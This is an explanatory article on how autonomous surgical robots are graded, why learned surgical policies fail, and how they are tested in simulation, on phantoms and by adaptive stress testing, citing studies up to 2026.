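# How autonomous surgical robots are tested before clinical use, and how far their AI can be relied on

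## What is an autonomous surgical robot, and what do robots in hospitals do today?

A surgical robot is a machine whose computer-controlled motors hold, position or move a surgical instrument. An autonomous surgical robot carries out at least part of an operation without a person guiding each movement. Most surgical robots in hospitals cannot do this, and the few that can are limited to one narrow task, such as milling a bone. Research groups' robots have cut, clipped and sewn soft tissue by themselves, on artificial organs, on organs taken from animals and in live animals.

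### Keyhole surgery and the teleoperated robot

In keyhole surgery, also called laparoscopic or minimally invasive surgery, the surgeon makes several small cuts instead of one long one. A thin camera, the endoscope, goes in through one cut and long-handled instruments go in through the others, while the surgeon watches the picture on a screen. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) notes that patients recover faster and have a lower risk of complications. The instruments are harder for the surgeon to control, because each one pivots where it passes through the body wall, so its tip moves left when the hand moves right, and an ordinary straight instrument has no wrist.

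Robots such as the da Vinci, made by the Californian company Intuitive, restore much of the lost dexterity. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices can be sold in the United States, describes the usual parts in its public guidance page *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*. The surgeon sits at a console with a three-dimensional view from the endoscope. A cart at the bedside has three or four jointed arms that hold the camera and the instruments. A second cart holds supporting equipment, such as the unit that supplies electric current for cutting and sealing tissue. The da Vinci's instruments have wrists, and its computer can scale down the surgeon's movements and filter out tremor. In this arrangement, called teleoperation, the surgeon moves the instruments through the console and the robot makes no decisions about the operation. For that reason, the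 FDA tells patients that such a device "is not actually a robot".

Teleoperation is now routine. Intuitive's *20 Million Patients Benefit from da Vinci Surgery Globally* (2026) reports that surgeons performed more than 3.1 million da Vinci procedures in 2025, and had operated on more than 20 million patients with the system by the end of that year. Intuitive (2026) counted 11,710 installed da Vinci systems on 30 June 2026, 12% more than a year earlier. Bannon's *What Intuitive Surgical (ISRG) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (2026) reports that surgeons performed more than 10,000 procedures a day in the third quarter, at nearly 7,000 customers in more than 70 countries. Surgeons controlled the robot in all of these operations, so the results are only weak evidence of how a robot would perform without a surgeon controlling it.

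### The six levels of autonomy

Researchers usually grade autonomy on a scale from 0 to 5, an idea borrowed from self-driving cars. Several versions of the scale exist. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) defines the levels by how the surgeon and the machine divide the work. The examples for levels 4 and 5 below are imaginary, because Lee and colleagues found no machine at either level on the American market.

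| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | There is no robot. The surgeon does everything. | Gallbladder removal with hand-held keyhole instruments |
| 1, robot assistance | The surgeon controls every movement directly and continuously. The robot steadies, scales or restrains the motion. | The da Vinci |
| 2, task autonomy | The surgeon supplies the settings and picks a preprogrammed action. The robot carries it out. | CorPath GRX, which has a set of automated movements for steering devices through blood vessels |
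| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot proposes plans for this patient. The surgeon chooses or revises one, and the robot carries it out. | TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip replacements |
| 4, high-level autonomy | The robot picks the best plan itself. The surgeon approves it and supervises. | A robot that removes a gallbladder after one approval and asks for help only when its uncertainty passes a safe limit |
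| 5, full autonomy | The robot plans and operates without approval and copes with every complication. | A robot that takes a patient from scan to closed wound, bleeding included |

The step from level 3 to level 4 is larger than the wording suggests, because a level 4 robot must be able to finish the procedure even if the surgeon never intervenes, while a level 3 robot can rely on the person in the room to step in. The names of the levels also vary between versions of the scale. Nagy and Haidegger call level 3 "supervised autonomy". Most roboticists use that phrase more loosely, for whenever a robot carries out a task by itself while a person watches and can stop it or take over.

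### Who generates, selects, executes and monitors?

In technical report TR 60601-4-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2017), which publishes standards for electrical equipment, instead splits the work of any medical machine into four functions and considers how far the machine performs each one. To close off a small duct, for example, the surgeon or the machine must watch the state of the tissue and instruments (monitor), work out where a clip could go (generate), choose one of those places (select) and place the clip (execute). With a da Vinci, the surgeon performs all four functions, though the machine helps with the last. A bone-milling robot helps to generate the plan and executes the cut, but the surgeon makes the selection.

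The scheme gives each device a profile instead of the single number assigned by the levels. If each function belongs either to a person or to the machine, sixteen arrangements are possible, and a six-step scale has to merge some of them. The profile also applies to devices that have some autonomy but are not robots. One of the IEC's worked examples is the automated external defibrillator, which analyses a heart rhythm and prompts or delivers a shock.

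Designers of learned surgical software have begun to use the four functions to specify how much the machine should do on its own. *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery* (2026) describes an assistant at levels 2 to 3 whose software generates options for moving the instruments, monitors the tissue and its own uncertainty, and executes small manoeuvres within set limits. The surgeon chooses the task and can override the machine at any moment.

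The IEC report has separate clauses on the operator's awareness of the situation, on reaction time, and on whether an operator can detect the machine's errors. Lee and colleagues' objection that it covers only technical measures and neglects how people and robots work together therefore seems too harsh. The report does lack a short label that a surgeon or a hospital buyer can remember, which probably explains why the levels have prevailed in the medical literature.

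### What the FDA has cleared

Lee and colleagues used their scale to survey the American market. They downloaded every record since January 2015 from two FDA databases of device decisions and also searched the agency's register of device identifiers. They ran the full search twice in 2023, the second time in December. After removing duplicates, one researcher screened 37,981 records by hand, read 6,445 documents, and sorted the relevant ones into 49 distinct robots. They excluded radiotherapy machines and navigation systems with no moving parts, and graded each robot by its most autonomous capability.

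Of the 49 robots, 42 (86%) were at level 1, four (8%) at level 2 and three (6%) at level 3. The level 3 robots were the TSolution One, the ARTAS iX, which harvests hair follicles for transplants, and the iSR'obot Mona Lisa, which proposes a plan for a prostate biopsy and positions the needle guide. Two of them date from 2011 and the third from 2015. No new level 3 robot appeared in the next eight years, and the newer robots above level 1 were all at level 2. Clinical test data accompanied all three level 3 robots and three of the four at level 2, but only 13 of the 42 at level 1.

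The percentages count robot models, and they would be very different if they counted operations. The da Vinci, used in millions of procedures a year, counts the same in the 86% as a robot owned by a handful of clinics. The grades are also based partly on manufacturers' own websites, and a single person matched the documents to the machines.

FDA documents mentioned machine learning for only two of the 49 robots, where it helped to match the patient's position to a scan, steer the camera, or take measurements. The makers of three more robots advertised machine learning on their websites, but the robots' FDA summaries did not mention it. Lee and colleagues did not try to explain the mismatch.

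### Why authors grade the same machine differently

Pescio, Marzola and colleagues (2026) grade the same robots lower. In *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, they write that most commercial systems are still at level 0. They agree with Lee and colleagues about what a da Vinci does, but define level 0 differently. Lee and colleagues reserve level 0 for surgery without any robotic equipment, so a teleoperated robot, which at least filters tremor, starts at level 1. Pescio and colleagues use level 0 for machines with no autonomy, which include teleoperated robots.

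A second disagreement concerns the AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a jet of water. Lee and colleagues put it at level 2. Khanna, Raison and colleagues (2025), in *At the cutting edge*, present it as an example of level 3, although they say they use Lee's scale and repeat its count of three level 3 robots, which excludes the AquaBeam. They reason that level 2 robots enhance a surgeon's work while level 3 robots perform a procedure without direct control, and the AquaBeam does perform the cutting. But they also say that the surgeon first defines the depth and angle of the jet and the outline of the tissue to remove. On Lee's definition, a robot reaches level 3 only if it proposes the plan, so level 2 fits better. The IEC's terms leave little room for disagreement, because the surgeon generates and selects, and the machine executes.

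The Senhance, a keyhole robot with a console much like the da Vinci's, shows how much a single feature can affect a robot's grade. When the FDA announced its clearance, it used its stock phrase that the device "is not actually a robot". Lee and colleagues place it at level 2, chiefly because of features such as automated camera control, although a surgeon still moves the instruments that touch the patient.

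A robot's level of autonomy can be understood only with the definition behind it, and it does not measure danger. Lee and colleagues say that risk depends on the procedure. Harvesting a hair follicle at level 3 endangers a patient less than a slip at level 1 beside a large artery. Nagy and Haidegger propose reporting two more scores alongside the level of autonomy, one for the complexity of the surroundings and one for the difficulty of the task.

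### Programmed plans and learned policies

The levels also do not describe how the software arrives at a movement, which matters at least as much for testing. Bone-milling robots follow a programmed plan. The FDA's product definition for one class of these robots, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces, covers planning before the operation and then execution "under user supervision". Software builds a three-dimensional model of the bone from a scan, the surgeon approves the shape of the cut, and the computer calculates a path for the cutter. Bone keeps its shape between the scan and the operation, so the path remains valid once the robot has located the bone in space. An engineer can inspect the path and check it against limits before the cutter turns.

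Soft tissue stretches, slides, bleeds and changes shape with every touch, so a path planned from a scan taken the day before would soon miss its target. Researchers have therefore turned to learned policies. A policy is the software that turns camera images and sensor readings into the robot's next movements. In a learned policy, a neural network (a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers) learns how to do this from data instead of following rules written by a person.

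The most common method for this is imitation learning, which trains the policy on recordings of people doing the task. A surgeon teleoperates the robot through the task many times while a computer records the camera images and instrument movements at each instant. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, the policy predicts the surgeon's movement from the images and readings at each recorded instant. Training adjusts the network to minimise the squared difference between the predicted and actual movements, averaged over all the recorded instants. The trained policy then repeatedly receives a live image and outputs a short movement until the task ends. SRT-H, a Johns Hopkins robot for gallbladder surgery, learned from recordings of surgeons.

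Many research robots combine the two approaches. Khanna and colleagues describe how STAR, a research robot that sews bowel, uses a neural network to find the tissue and follow its motion. A separate planner lays out the stitches for the surgeon to choose from or modify. Robots that cut bone can also use a learned policy instead of a fixed plan. *ArthroCut* (2026) applies one to knee replacement, and the policy outputs movements in a form that other software can verify. When a learned policy controls more of the movement, less can be inspected in advance, so the case for the robot's safety has to depend more on how it behaves in trials.

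### Autonomy in the clinic in late 2026

In ordinary clinical use, robots still act autonomously only on limited tasks that a clinician has set up or approved, such as milling bone to a plan, cutting prostate tissue inside a drawn outline, aiming a biopsy needle, or harvesting hair follicles. In soft-tissue keyhole surgery, the surgeon moves the instruments. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) cites a May 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Urology* that describes autonomous soft-tissue surgery as being at an early stage, with advanced demonstrations only in animals and on organs outside the body. No robot in routine hospital use removes a gallbladder or joins two ends of bowel under a learned policy.

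### The usual order of tests

Developers usually test surgical robots in stages, from cheap and harmless to expensive and risky. They start in simulation, where a computer model stands in for the robot, the patient or both. Then they move to a phantom, an artificial model of an organ or body part, which can be anything from a board with pegs to a lifelike silicone organ. Ex vivo tests use tissue or organs removed from a body, which have real texture and anatomical variety but no breathing or heartbeat. In vivo tests take place in a living body, first in animals and then in a small number of closely monitored patients. When Nagy and Haidegger surveyed the field in 2022, most groups were working on simplified silicone phantoms, some had tried ex vivo tissue and very few had operated in vivo. The training exercise that researchers had automated most often was peg transfer, in which the robot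 moves small objects from one peg to another.

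## Why do learned surgical robots fail?

Peg transfer is one short task, while an operation is a long series of tasks, each starting from the state the last one left behind. A robot that does well at each task separately can therefore still fail at the whole operation.

### Compounding error and recovery

If an operation has n independent steps and each succeeds with probability p, the whole operation succeeds with probability pⁿ. For 17 steps at 99% each, that is 0.99¹⁷, or about 84%, so a robot would fail roughly one operation in six. To succeed in 99% of operations, the robot would need a success rate of about 99.94% at each step, or one failure in about 1,700 steps.

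*Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen et al., 2026) measured this decline in suturing. Four policies tried to put a stitch in a silicone pad, which meant picking up the needle, passing it between instruments, driving it through the pad, pulling it out and tying a knot. The best policy, GR00T-H, completed the first two stages in all 20 attempts, the third in 12, and the final knot in 5. The other three never finished a stitch.

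Researchers also tested GR00T-H on pork belly, dividing a suture into 29 steps and testing each one separately ten times. The average success rate was 64%, but a complete suture requires every step to succeed. The two steps that cut the thread succeeded in only 2 and 3 of 10 attempts. If those steps are independent, the robot would complete both about 6% of the time, even before counting the other 27 steps.

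The formula is only a rough guide because real steps affect one another. A poor grip on the needle, for example, makes the next stitch harder. Errors also build up within a step. A policy trained by behaviour cloning has been trained mostly on positions that a competent operator passes through. A small error moves the instrument slightly away from those positions, which makes the policy's next prediction a little worse, and the instrument drifts further.

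A robot that can correct its failed steps is more likely to complete a procedure. If each step succeeds at first with probability p, and the robot corrects a share r of its failed steps, each step ends well with probability p + (1 − p)r. With p = 0.99 and r = 0.9, this probability is 0.999, and all 17 steps succeed about 98% of the time. The gallbladder robot SRT-H relies on this kind of recovery. According to *SRT-H* (2025), its training data include recordings of people correcting deliberate mistakes.

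A robot can try again after a missed grasp, but not after cutting the wrong duct. If failures in three of the 17 steps can't be corrected (r = 0), the success rate falls from 98% to about 96%, and those three steps cause most of the remaining failures. The robot also has to notice a failure before it can correct it.

### Distribution shift

A policy learns from a limited range of conditions. Distribution shift is any difference between those conditions and those in which the policy is used, even one that looks trivial to a person.

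*SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy on 500 recordings of a da Vinci research robot picking up a needle from a suture pad. The policy used ACT, a fairly small imitation-learning network that outputs movements in short batches. It succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts on the pad, but in only 1 of 20 when the needle lay on pig liver and gallbladder. When the researchers doubled the number of pad recordings, successes rose to 19 of 20 on the pad and fell to 0 of 20 on pig tissue. A difference of one attempt is too small to show that the extra recordings did harm, but they clearly did not help on pig tissue.

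Moving the camera can also cause a shift. In *Overcoming Imperfect Kinematics in Surgical Robotics Through Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Learning* (2026), ACT succeeded 95% of the time with the camera in its original place, 35% after the camera moved by 3 cm, and 15% after it turned by 10 degrees. A policy designed to tolerate such changes did better, but its success rate still fell from 95% to 65% after the move and 40% after the turn.

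Some shifts happen gradually. During the suturing tests by Nelson and colleagues, wear changed how the cable-driven instruments responded, and the team had to replace wrist cameras with ones that had slightly different optics. ACT did worse than in its originally published results. GR00T-H handled these changes better, though the study did not separate the effects of wear and the new cameras.

Moving a system to another hospital changes the equipment, the surgeons and their habits all at once. The best evidence on this comes from software that watches an operation and labels its current phase, such as dissection or clipping. Renz-Kiefel, Lünse and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-hospital transferability of AI*, tested such software on 21 gallbladder removals that they had recorded themselves. Software trained only on their own recordings labelled about 79.7% correctly. Software trained only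 on 104 public recordings of operations from three centres did significantly worse, even though that set was about five times as large. Training on both sets gave the best result.

These programs did not move any instruments, but some surgical policies depend on similar software to determine which step comes next. In a study of appendix removal in rabbits, the phase predictor stopped working with the endoscope used for the live operations, so the surgeon had to select each phase by hand.

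### Tissue that moves, bleeds and hides landmarks

Soft tissue causes distribution shift during the operation because the scene at each step depends on how the robot handled the tissue in earlier steps. Bleeding changes the colour of the scene and covers the structures that the policy uses to navigate.

Chen and colleagues also tested cutting the gallbladder's duct or artery after three clips had closed it. ACT trained only on a gallbladder phantom made the cut in 16 of 20 attempts on the phantom and in 3 of 20 on ex vivo gallbladders. It also succeeded in 3 of 20 attempts on abnormal specimens, in which the duct and artery had swapped places or still had tissue covering them. When phantom-trained policies failed on real tissue, they often went to the wrong depth or approached the wrong tube. A smooth and otherwise well-executed movement can still cut the wrong tube, which can gravely injure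 a patient.

Depth is hard to judge from an endoscope image, particularly on wet, reflective tissue. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) names depth perception as one of the main things to improve before clinical use. Hidden landmarks can also cause failure. The policy in *Overcoming Imperfect Kinematics in Surgical Robotics Through Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Learning* steers by tracking selected points in the image, and its success rate dropped to zero when the researchers masked four of them.

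Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that GR00T-H also cannot detect torn tissue, a broken instrument or a patient who moves. When one of these occurs, it continues to output movements suited to an operation that is going as planned.

### Mistimed sensors

A policy combines several streams of data, such as camera images, instrument angles and insertion depth. If these streams arrive with different delays, the policy receives data that don't match any single moment, for example the instrument's current angle with its earlier depth.

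Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, found this timing fault in the sensors that recorded their surgeons' movements. The angle readings were about 25 milliseconds late and the depth readings about 349, mostly because the sensor's software smoothed them. The 325-millisecond gap covered more than three of the policy's movement steps. In simulated tests, policies trained on the corrected data lifted the appendix successfully 81% of the time, compared with 19% for those trained on the uncorrected data, although the correction reduced the error in measured depth by only about 1.3 millimetres.

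Delays can also appear after training, when a camera drops frames or freezes. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), a set of tests for general-purpose robots, includes outdated camera images for this reason. A robot working from an old image can make a movement that would have been sensible a moment earlier, so the fault is hard to detect from the movement alone.

### Failure without warning

The neural network controlling a robot outputs a movement for any image, even one unlike anything in its training data. Ordinary imitation learning gives it no way to stop and flag an unfamiliar scene. Engineers have tried to detect these scenes from the network's own outputs, on the theory that the outputs should be less certain when the scene is unlike the training data.

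*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested that theory on 320 failed runs of four tasks, such as picking up a needle and pulling back synthetic tissue. Ninety of the failures happened naturally, and the researchers provoked the rest. One warning signal, the spread of the policy's possible movements, caught 29% of the failures. Another, the disagreement among three separately trained copies of the policy, caught 32%. This second signal can miss failures because copies trained on the same recordings can easily agree on the same wrong movement. Neither signal caught more than 3 failures in 20 when blood droplets were drawn over the camera image, or any in 10 when the camera froze.

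A separate monitor did far better. Huang and colleagues trained it on successful runs to learn how the scene should change after a given command, and it raised an alarm when the scene changed differently. Using a camera on the instrument, it caught 95.6% of failures and raised false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs. On average, the alarm came about a second after the failure began. With a camera fixed further back, the monitor caught only 46% of failures. An endoscope also usually views the scene from a distance, so the lower figure may be the better guide for keyhole surgery. With the instrument camera, the monitor caught 99% of provoked failures but 88% of natural ones.

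A robot can recover only from the failures it detects. If the robot in the 17-step example could repair every failure it noticed, but noticed only 30% of them, the whole operation would succeed about 89% of the time. If it noticed 95.6%, the operation would succeed more than 99% of the time. Both figures assume that failures in surgery occur in the same mix as in the laboratory, which nobody has shown, and that the robot notices them before the damage is permanent.

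### Catheters in blood vessels

These problems affect reinforcement learning as well as imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error, usually in simulation, using a numerical reward that scores its performance. *Toward Safe Autonomous Robotic Endovascular Interventions using World Models* (Robertshaw, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to the first part of a thrombectomy, an operation that removes a clot from an artery supplying the brain. The robot pushes and turns a thin wire and a catheter from the groin, up the aorta and into an artery in the neck.

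Researchers compared two learning methods. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) learns which movement tends to bring the most reward in a given situation. TD-MPC2 also learns a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of a movement, and uses it to plan a few steps ahead. Both trained on simulated vessels built from ten patients' scans. In simulations of five other patients, SAC reached the target in 36% of attempts and TD-MPC2 in 58%. The researchers then tested both on a 3D-printed phantom under X-ray, five times per task.

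| Task | SAC, simulated | TD-MPC2, simulated | SAC, phantom | TD-MPC2, phantom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pelvic artery to top of descending aorta | 94% | 94% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Aorta to left common carotid | 8% | 38% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Aorta to right common carotid | 8% | 52% | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Left common carotid to left internal carotid | 16% | 38% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Right common carotid to right internal carotid | 54% | 66% | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
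| All tasks | 36% | 58% | 15 of 25 (60%) | 17 of 25 (68%) |

Both methods did better overall on the phantom than in simulation, but the phantom test was easier in two ways. The phantom copied the vessels of one of the ten patients used for training, while the simulated test used new patients. The robot also had five minutes for each attempt on the phantom, against about 27 seconds in simulation. So the phantom results show that the policies could control real wires and catheters, but not that they could navigate a new patient's vessels. The two methods differed by two successes in 25 on the phantom, which could easily be chance.

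Both scored zero on the left common carotid, which leaves the aorta at a sharp angle. The researchers included this task as a "superhuman" one because an expert cannot do it with the straight catheter they used. A clinician would pick a catheter with a bent tip, so the zero is partly due to the equipment. Still, TD-MPC2 succeeded in 38% of simulated attempts, and the researchers suspect that its technique depended on friction and stiffness that the real devices did not have.

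SAC failed ten times on the phantom. Four attempts entered the wrong branch, three ran out of time, two left the phantom where the aorta begins at the heart, and one ended with a coil in the device that the robot could not undo. TD-MPC2 failed eight times. Four attempts ran out of time, two entered the left carotid but did not advance the catheter far enough, one took the wrong branch, and one left through the start of the aorta. The policies received the position of the wire's tip, the position of the target and the last movement, but no map of the vessels between the tip and the target, which helps explain the wrong turns.

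In a patient, a timeout would delay the procedure by minutes, but a wire heading towards the heart could quickly do harm. In simulation, the average force at the wire's tip was 0.15 newtons with TD-MPC2, a tenth of the proposed threshold for rupturing a vessel, but the researchers did not measure force on the phantom.

### How programmed robots fail

A bone-milling robot fails differently from a learned robot, but it can also fail without warning. Before cutting, it has to match the patient's bone to the scan, a step called registration. If the match is 3 millimetres off to one side, the robot smoothly mills the whole planned shape 3 millimetres out of place.

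The programmed robot's error has one source, and the surgeon can check it by touching a known point on the bone with a tracked probe and seeing whether the computer shows that point in the right place. A learned policy has no equivalent check, because its next movement depends on the whole image and it may fail on a combination of lighting, blood and anatomy that no one thought to test. The tests with a displaced camera show that it can also have calibration errors like those of older robots.

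Engineers could restrict a learned policy with programmed limits, such as regions the instrument must not enter, but few have done so. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 220 studies and found that fewer than 3% of the applied ones reported explicit safety constraints on learning, formal verification (a mathematical proof that software obeys a rule) or tests designed around regulators' requirements.

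### Would more data and larger models cure the failures?

The argument for training surgical robots on more data is that language and vision models became more general and more robust as their training sets grew larger and more varied. Surgical robots have had very little training data. Before 2026, the largest open set of recordings from one surgical robot lasted about 20 hours. Open-H-Embodiment, which Nelson and colleagues assembled from more than 50 institutions, has 780 hours of video with matching robot movements from 20 kinds of robot. They trained GR00T-H on 601 of those hours, starting from a general-purpose robot model already trained on images, text and data from other robots.

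The extra training helped GR00T-H. GR00T-H and ACT both scored about 47% on average across the parts of the suturing task when trained on a third of the suturing recordings, about two hours. With all six hours, GR00T-H reached about 73% and ACT about 50%. On an unfamiliar wound under different lighting, GR00T-H averaged 54%, compared with 30% for the general model it was built from and 5% for ACT.

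Video without recorded movements also helps, and it is much easier to obtain. Chen and colleagues took videos of real operations, estimated the instruments' movements from the images, and added 500 such clips to the 500 pad recordings. ACT's success on pig tissue rose from 1 in 20 to 10 in 20. When the researchers replaced the estimated movements with zeros, it succeeded only 2 times in 20, so the policy needed to learn how the instruments moved as well as what tissue looks like. In *Surgical WAM*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to predict surgical video, then trained it to control a robot. The video training raised its average success on four simulated tasks from 63.5% to 77.8%.

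But larger models do not always perform better. π0, a large general-purpose robot model, gave the best results of four policies when Wang and colleagues taught a robot arm to grab, pull and release the thread for a surgeon. It handled changed backgrounds best and completed 92% of stitches in a live trial. In the needle task of Chen and colleagues, the same model did worse than the much smaller ACT on the pad and succeeded only 5 times in 20 on pig tissue, even with the added videos. This may be because following a thread tolerates larger errors than gripping a needle. Chen and colleagues conclude that general robot training may not be enough for precise surgical work.

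The contents of the large dataset also limit what a policy can learn from it. Of the 780 hours, 489 come from operations with one robot model, the Versius, and only 3 come from live animals. Nearly all the recordings show successful work, so a policy has few examples of problems or how to correct them. More varied recordings could fix this, and the results so far justify collecting them.

GR00T-H finished 5 of 20 sutures, which corresponds to a success rate of about 76% at each of the five stages. To finish 99 of 100, it would need a success rate of about 99.8% at each stage, a roughly 120-fold reduction in failures per stage.

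## What can be tested in simulation and on the bench?

A robot that fails once in 500 attempts will usually complete 20 test attempts without failing. Simulation lets developers run far more attempts than a laboratory could, without using animals or wearing out instruments. It also allows closed-loop tests, in which each of the policy's movements changes the next image it receives. Offline error, the difference between a policy's predicted movements and recorded ones, is even easier to measure. But it can mislead about safety because the policy's mistakes don't affect what happens next.

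### Building a surgical simulator

*Contact-Stable Deformable Tissue Simulation Using Implicit Integration and Live-Pose Grasp Constraints* (Oh, Yee and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator for removing an appendix through keyhole incisions. To build it, the researchers started with a minute of video of a rabbit's abdominal organs, taken from above by a camera that records distance as well as colour. Software removed the surgeon's instruments from the picture by setting each pixel to its median across nearby frames in which no instrument covered that spot. It then outlined the organs. The camera recorded only their upper surfaces, so the researchers gave each organ a rounded underside.

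To make the simulated organs soft, the researchers divided them into about 44,000 tetrahedra with a median edge length of about 1.6 mm. Each tetrahedron resists stretching and squashing like a small piece of rubber. How strongly it resists depends on its Young's modulus, a measure of stiffness. The researchers used published measurements of 12 kilopascals for the appendix and 15 to 30 kilopascals for the stomach and bowel. The computer recalculates the position of every corner 480 times per simulated second from the elastic forces, gravity and contact with the instruments. Real organs also hang from membranes and ligaments, which the camera could not record, so the researchers pinned about 42% of the corners in place.

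The robot model has two arms, each holding an instrument 5 mm wide that passes through a 6 mm port in the body wall. A simulated endoscope with the same lens measurements as the real one supplies the images, and the policy sends movements to the model as it would to a real robot.

With ordinary friction between the jaws and the tissue, the simulated appendix slipped out in all 15 test lifts. The researchers then made the tissue stick to the jaws once the jaws had closed on it. With this change, the grip held in 13 of 15 lifts, and the calculation became unstable in the other two. The change makes the simulator usable, but the simulated tissue can no longer slip or tear in the jaws. A policy that pulled hard enough to tear a real appendix could therefore still pass.

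### What carries over to a real robot?

Simulators are most reliable for the movements of rigid parts with known dimensions. An important example is the pivoting of a keyhole instrument, which must turn about a fixed point at the incision, called the remote centre of motion, so that it does not tear the body wall. The pivot error is the distance between that point and the instrument's shaft. Oh and colleagues ran six controllers 140 times in total, and the robot gripped the tissue in 84 runs. In those 84 runs, the pivot error stayed within 3 mm in 79 and never exceeded 5 mm, the limit at which the real robot stops.

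The simulated tissue was much less accurate. The researchers reproduced five of the surgeon's real lifts and compared how far points along the appendix moved. The simulator's typical error was 11.8 mm. Assuming that the appendix did not move gave an error of 14.2 mm. Assuming that it moved rigidly with the instrument, a crude guess that uses no physics, gave 5.9 mm, about half the simulator's error. Raising the appendix's stiffness from 6 to 192 kilopascals reduced the simulator's error only from 12.3 to 11.6 mm, so stiffness does not explain it. The most likely cause is the hidden attachments, which the researchers had to guess. They do not claim that their simulated tissue behaves realistically, and they recommend the simulator only for screening.

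A simulated success rate also depends on the definition of success. The last stage of the appendix task required the cutter's blades to close almost completely, to below 0.15 on a scale of opening. Only 5 of 522 human demonstrations met that standard. When the researchers rescored 576 of the robot's runs with cutoffs from 0.15 to 0.50, the number of passes ranged from 0 to 62. In the suturing simulator described in *SurgicAI* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a needle counts as correctly placed if its tip is within 5 mm of the entry point and its angle is within 10 degrees. Users can tighten these limits and would need to for fine stitching.

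Simulation can expose software faults even when its physics is wrong. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) describes tests of a robot that hands objects to people. The grip failure rate was 20% in simulation, against about 3% in trials with the real robot. The researchers adjusted the simulator until its rate was 1.6%, which made it more realistic but required already knowing the real rate. Their large batch of simulated runs also revealed an unanticipated crash, which happened when the motion-planning software took too long to respond.

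### Simulators learned from video

Another kind of simulator learns from recordings alone how tissue and instruments move, so it needs no stiffness values. In *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025) trained a video-generating network on recordings of a da Vinci research robot. The network receives the current camera image and the policy's next 12 movements, and generates the next 12 images. The last of these is the starting image for the next round.

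The researchers tested six policies (three models, each at two stages of training) on four suturing tasks, with ten attempts per task on the real robot. They then ran the same policies in the simulator from the same starting images. The real and simulated success rates had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. For individual tasks, the correlation ranged from 0.47 for passing the needle between instruments to 0.84 for tying knots.

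On average, simulated success rates were 14 percentage points higher than real ones. In some of the generated videos, a needle snapped into a gripper that had missed it. An earlier version of the simulator, trained only on successful attempts, overstated success by 32.5 points, so including failures in the training data makes the simulator more accurate. On ex vivo pig gallbladders, a version of the SRT-H policy succeeded in 7 of 9 real attempts and 8 of 9 simulated ones, but nine attempts are too few to show that simulated and real results agree closely.

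Zbinden and colleagues propose using the simulator to choose which policies to try on a real robot. The correlations are good enough for that, but an error of 14 points is too large for estimating a failure rate, because it is many times larger than any failure rate surgeons would accept for cutting or clipping.

### Digital copies of operating rooms

A simulator can also copy the room around the patient. Mathias Unberath, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University and co-founder of the company Semaphor Surgical, presented such work at a health-technology conference in Las Vegas in November 2026. According to Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (2026), researchers made a three-dimensional copy of an operating room from recordings of the real one. They can render the copy from any position a robot's camera might occupy. This matters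 because a mounted camera has a narrow view, and an obstruction or a change in lighting can alter what the robot does next.

In the demonstration, a humanoid robot had to clear away bottles and other objects left after surgery. The researchers tried variations of the task in the digital copy, selected one version of the software, and ran it on a physical robot in a mock operating room, where the robot relied on its own sensors. The physical run could reveal conditions that the simulation had missed. Bottles keep their shape, so this task avoids the soft-tissue problem that limits simulated surgery.

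Unberath argued that a robot that chooses its own movements needs more than tests of calibration and repeatability, which matter most for a robot with a fixed plan. Testers also have to vary the anatomy, the room and the course of events. A digital copy makes those variations easy to produce, but someone still has to decide which ones to try.

### Automated failure search

Trying conditions at random is inefficient when failures are rare. Adaptive stress testing gives the job of finding them to a second program, which learns to make the robot fail. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) sets out the procedure, which works like this in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*:

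1. The search program chooses a disturbance, such as a sensor error or a pedestrian's sudden step.
2. The simulator applies the disturbance and lets the system under test respond.
3. The simulator reports how probable the disturbance was and whether a failure has occurred.
4. The search program receives a reward for causing a failure, and a higher one if the disturbances were likely.
5. The program repeats the process many times, using reinforcement learning to find disturbances that earn more reward.

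*Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) describes a program that searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. Formally, it maximises P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ ∈ E, where each s is a state of the simulated world, each a is a disturbance, and E is the set of failures.

Suppose three small camera shifts in a row would lead an imaginary gallbladder robot to misplace a clip. If each shift has a probability of 1 in 10, the sequence has a probability of 1 in 1,000. A violent jolt, with a probability of only 1 in 10,000, might cause the same mistake. The search would favour the three small shifts because they are more likely, and finding them would also be more useful to an engineer. To run this search for real surgery, developers would need to know how often cameras shift, tissue bleeds and patients move.

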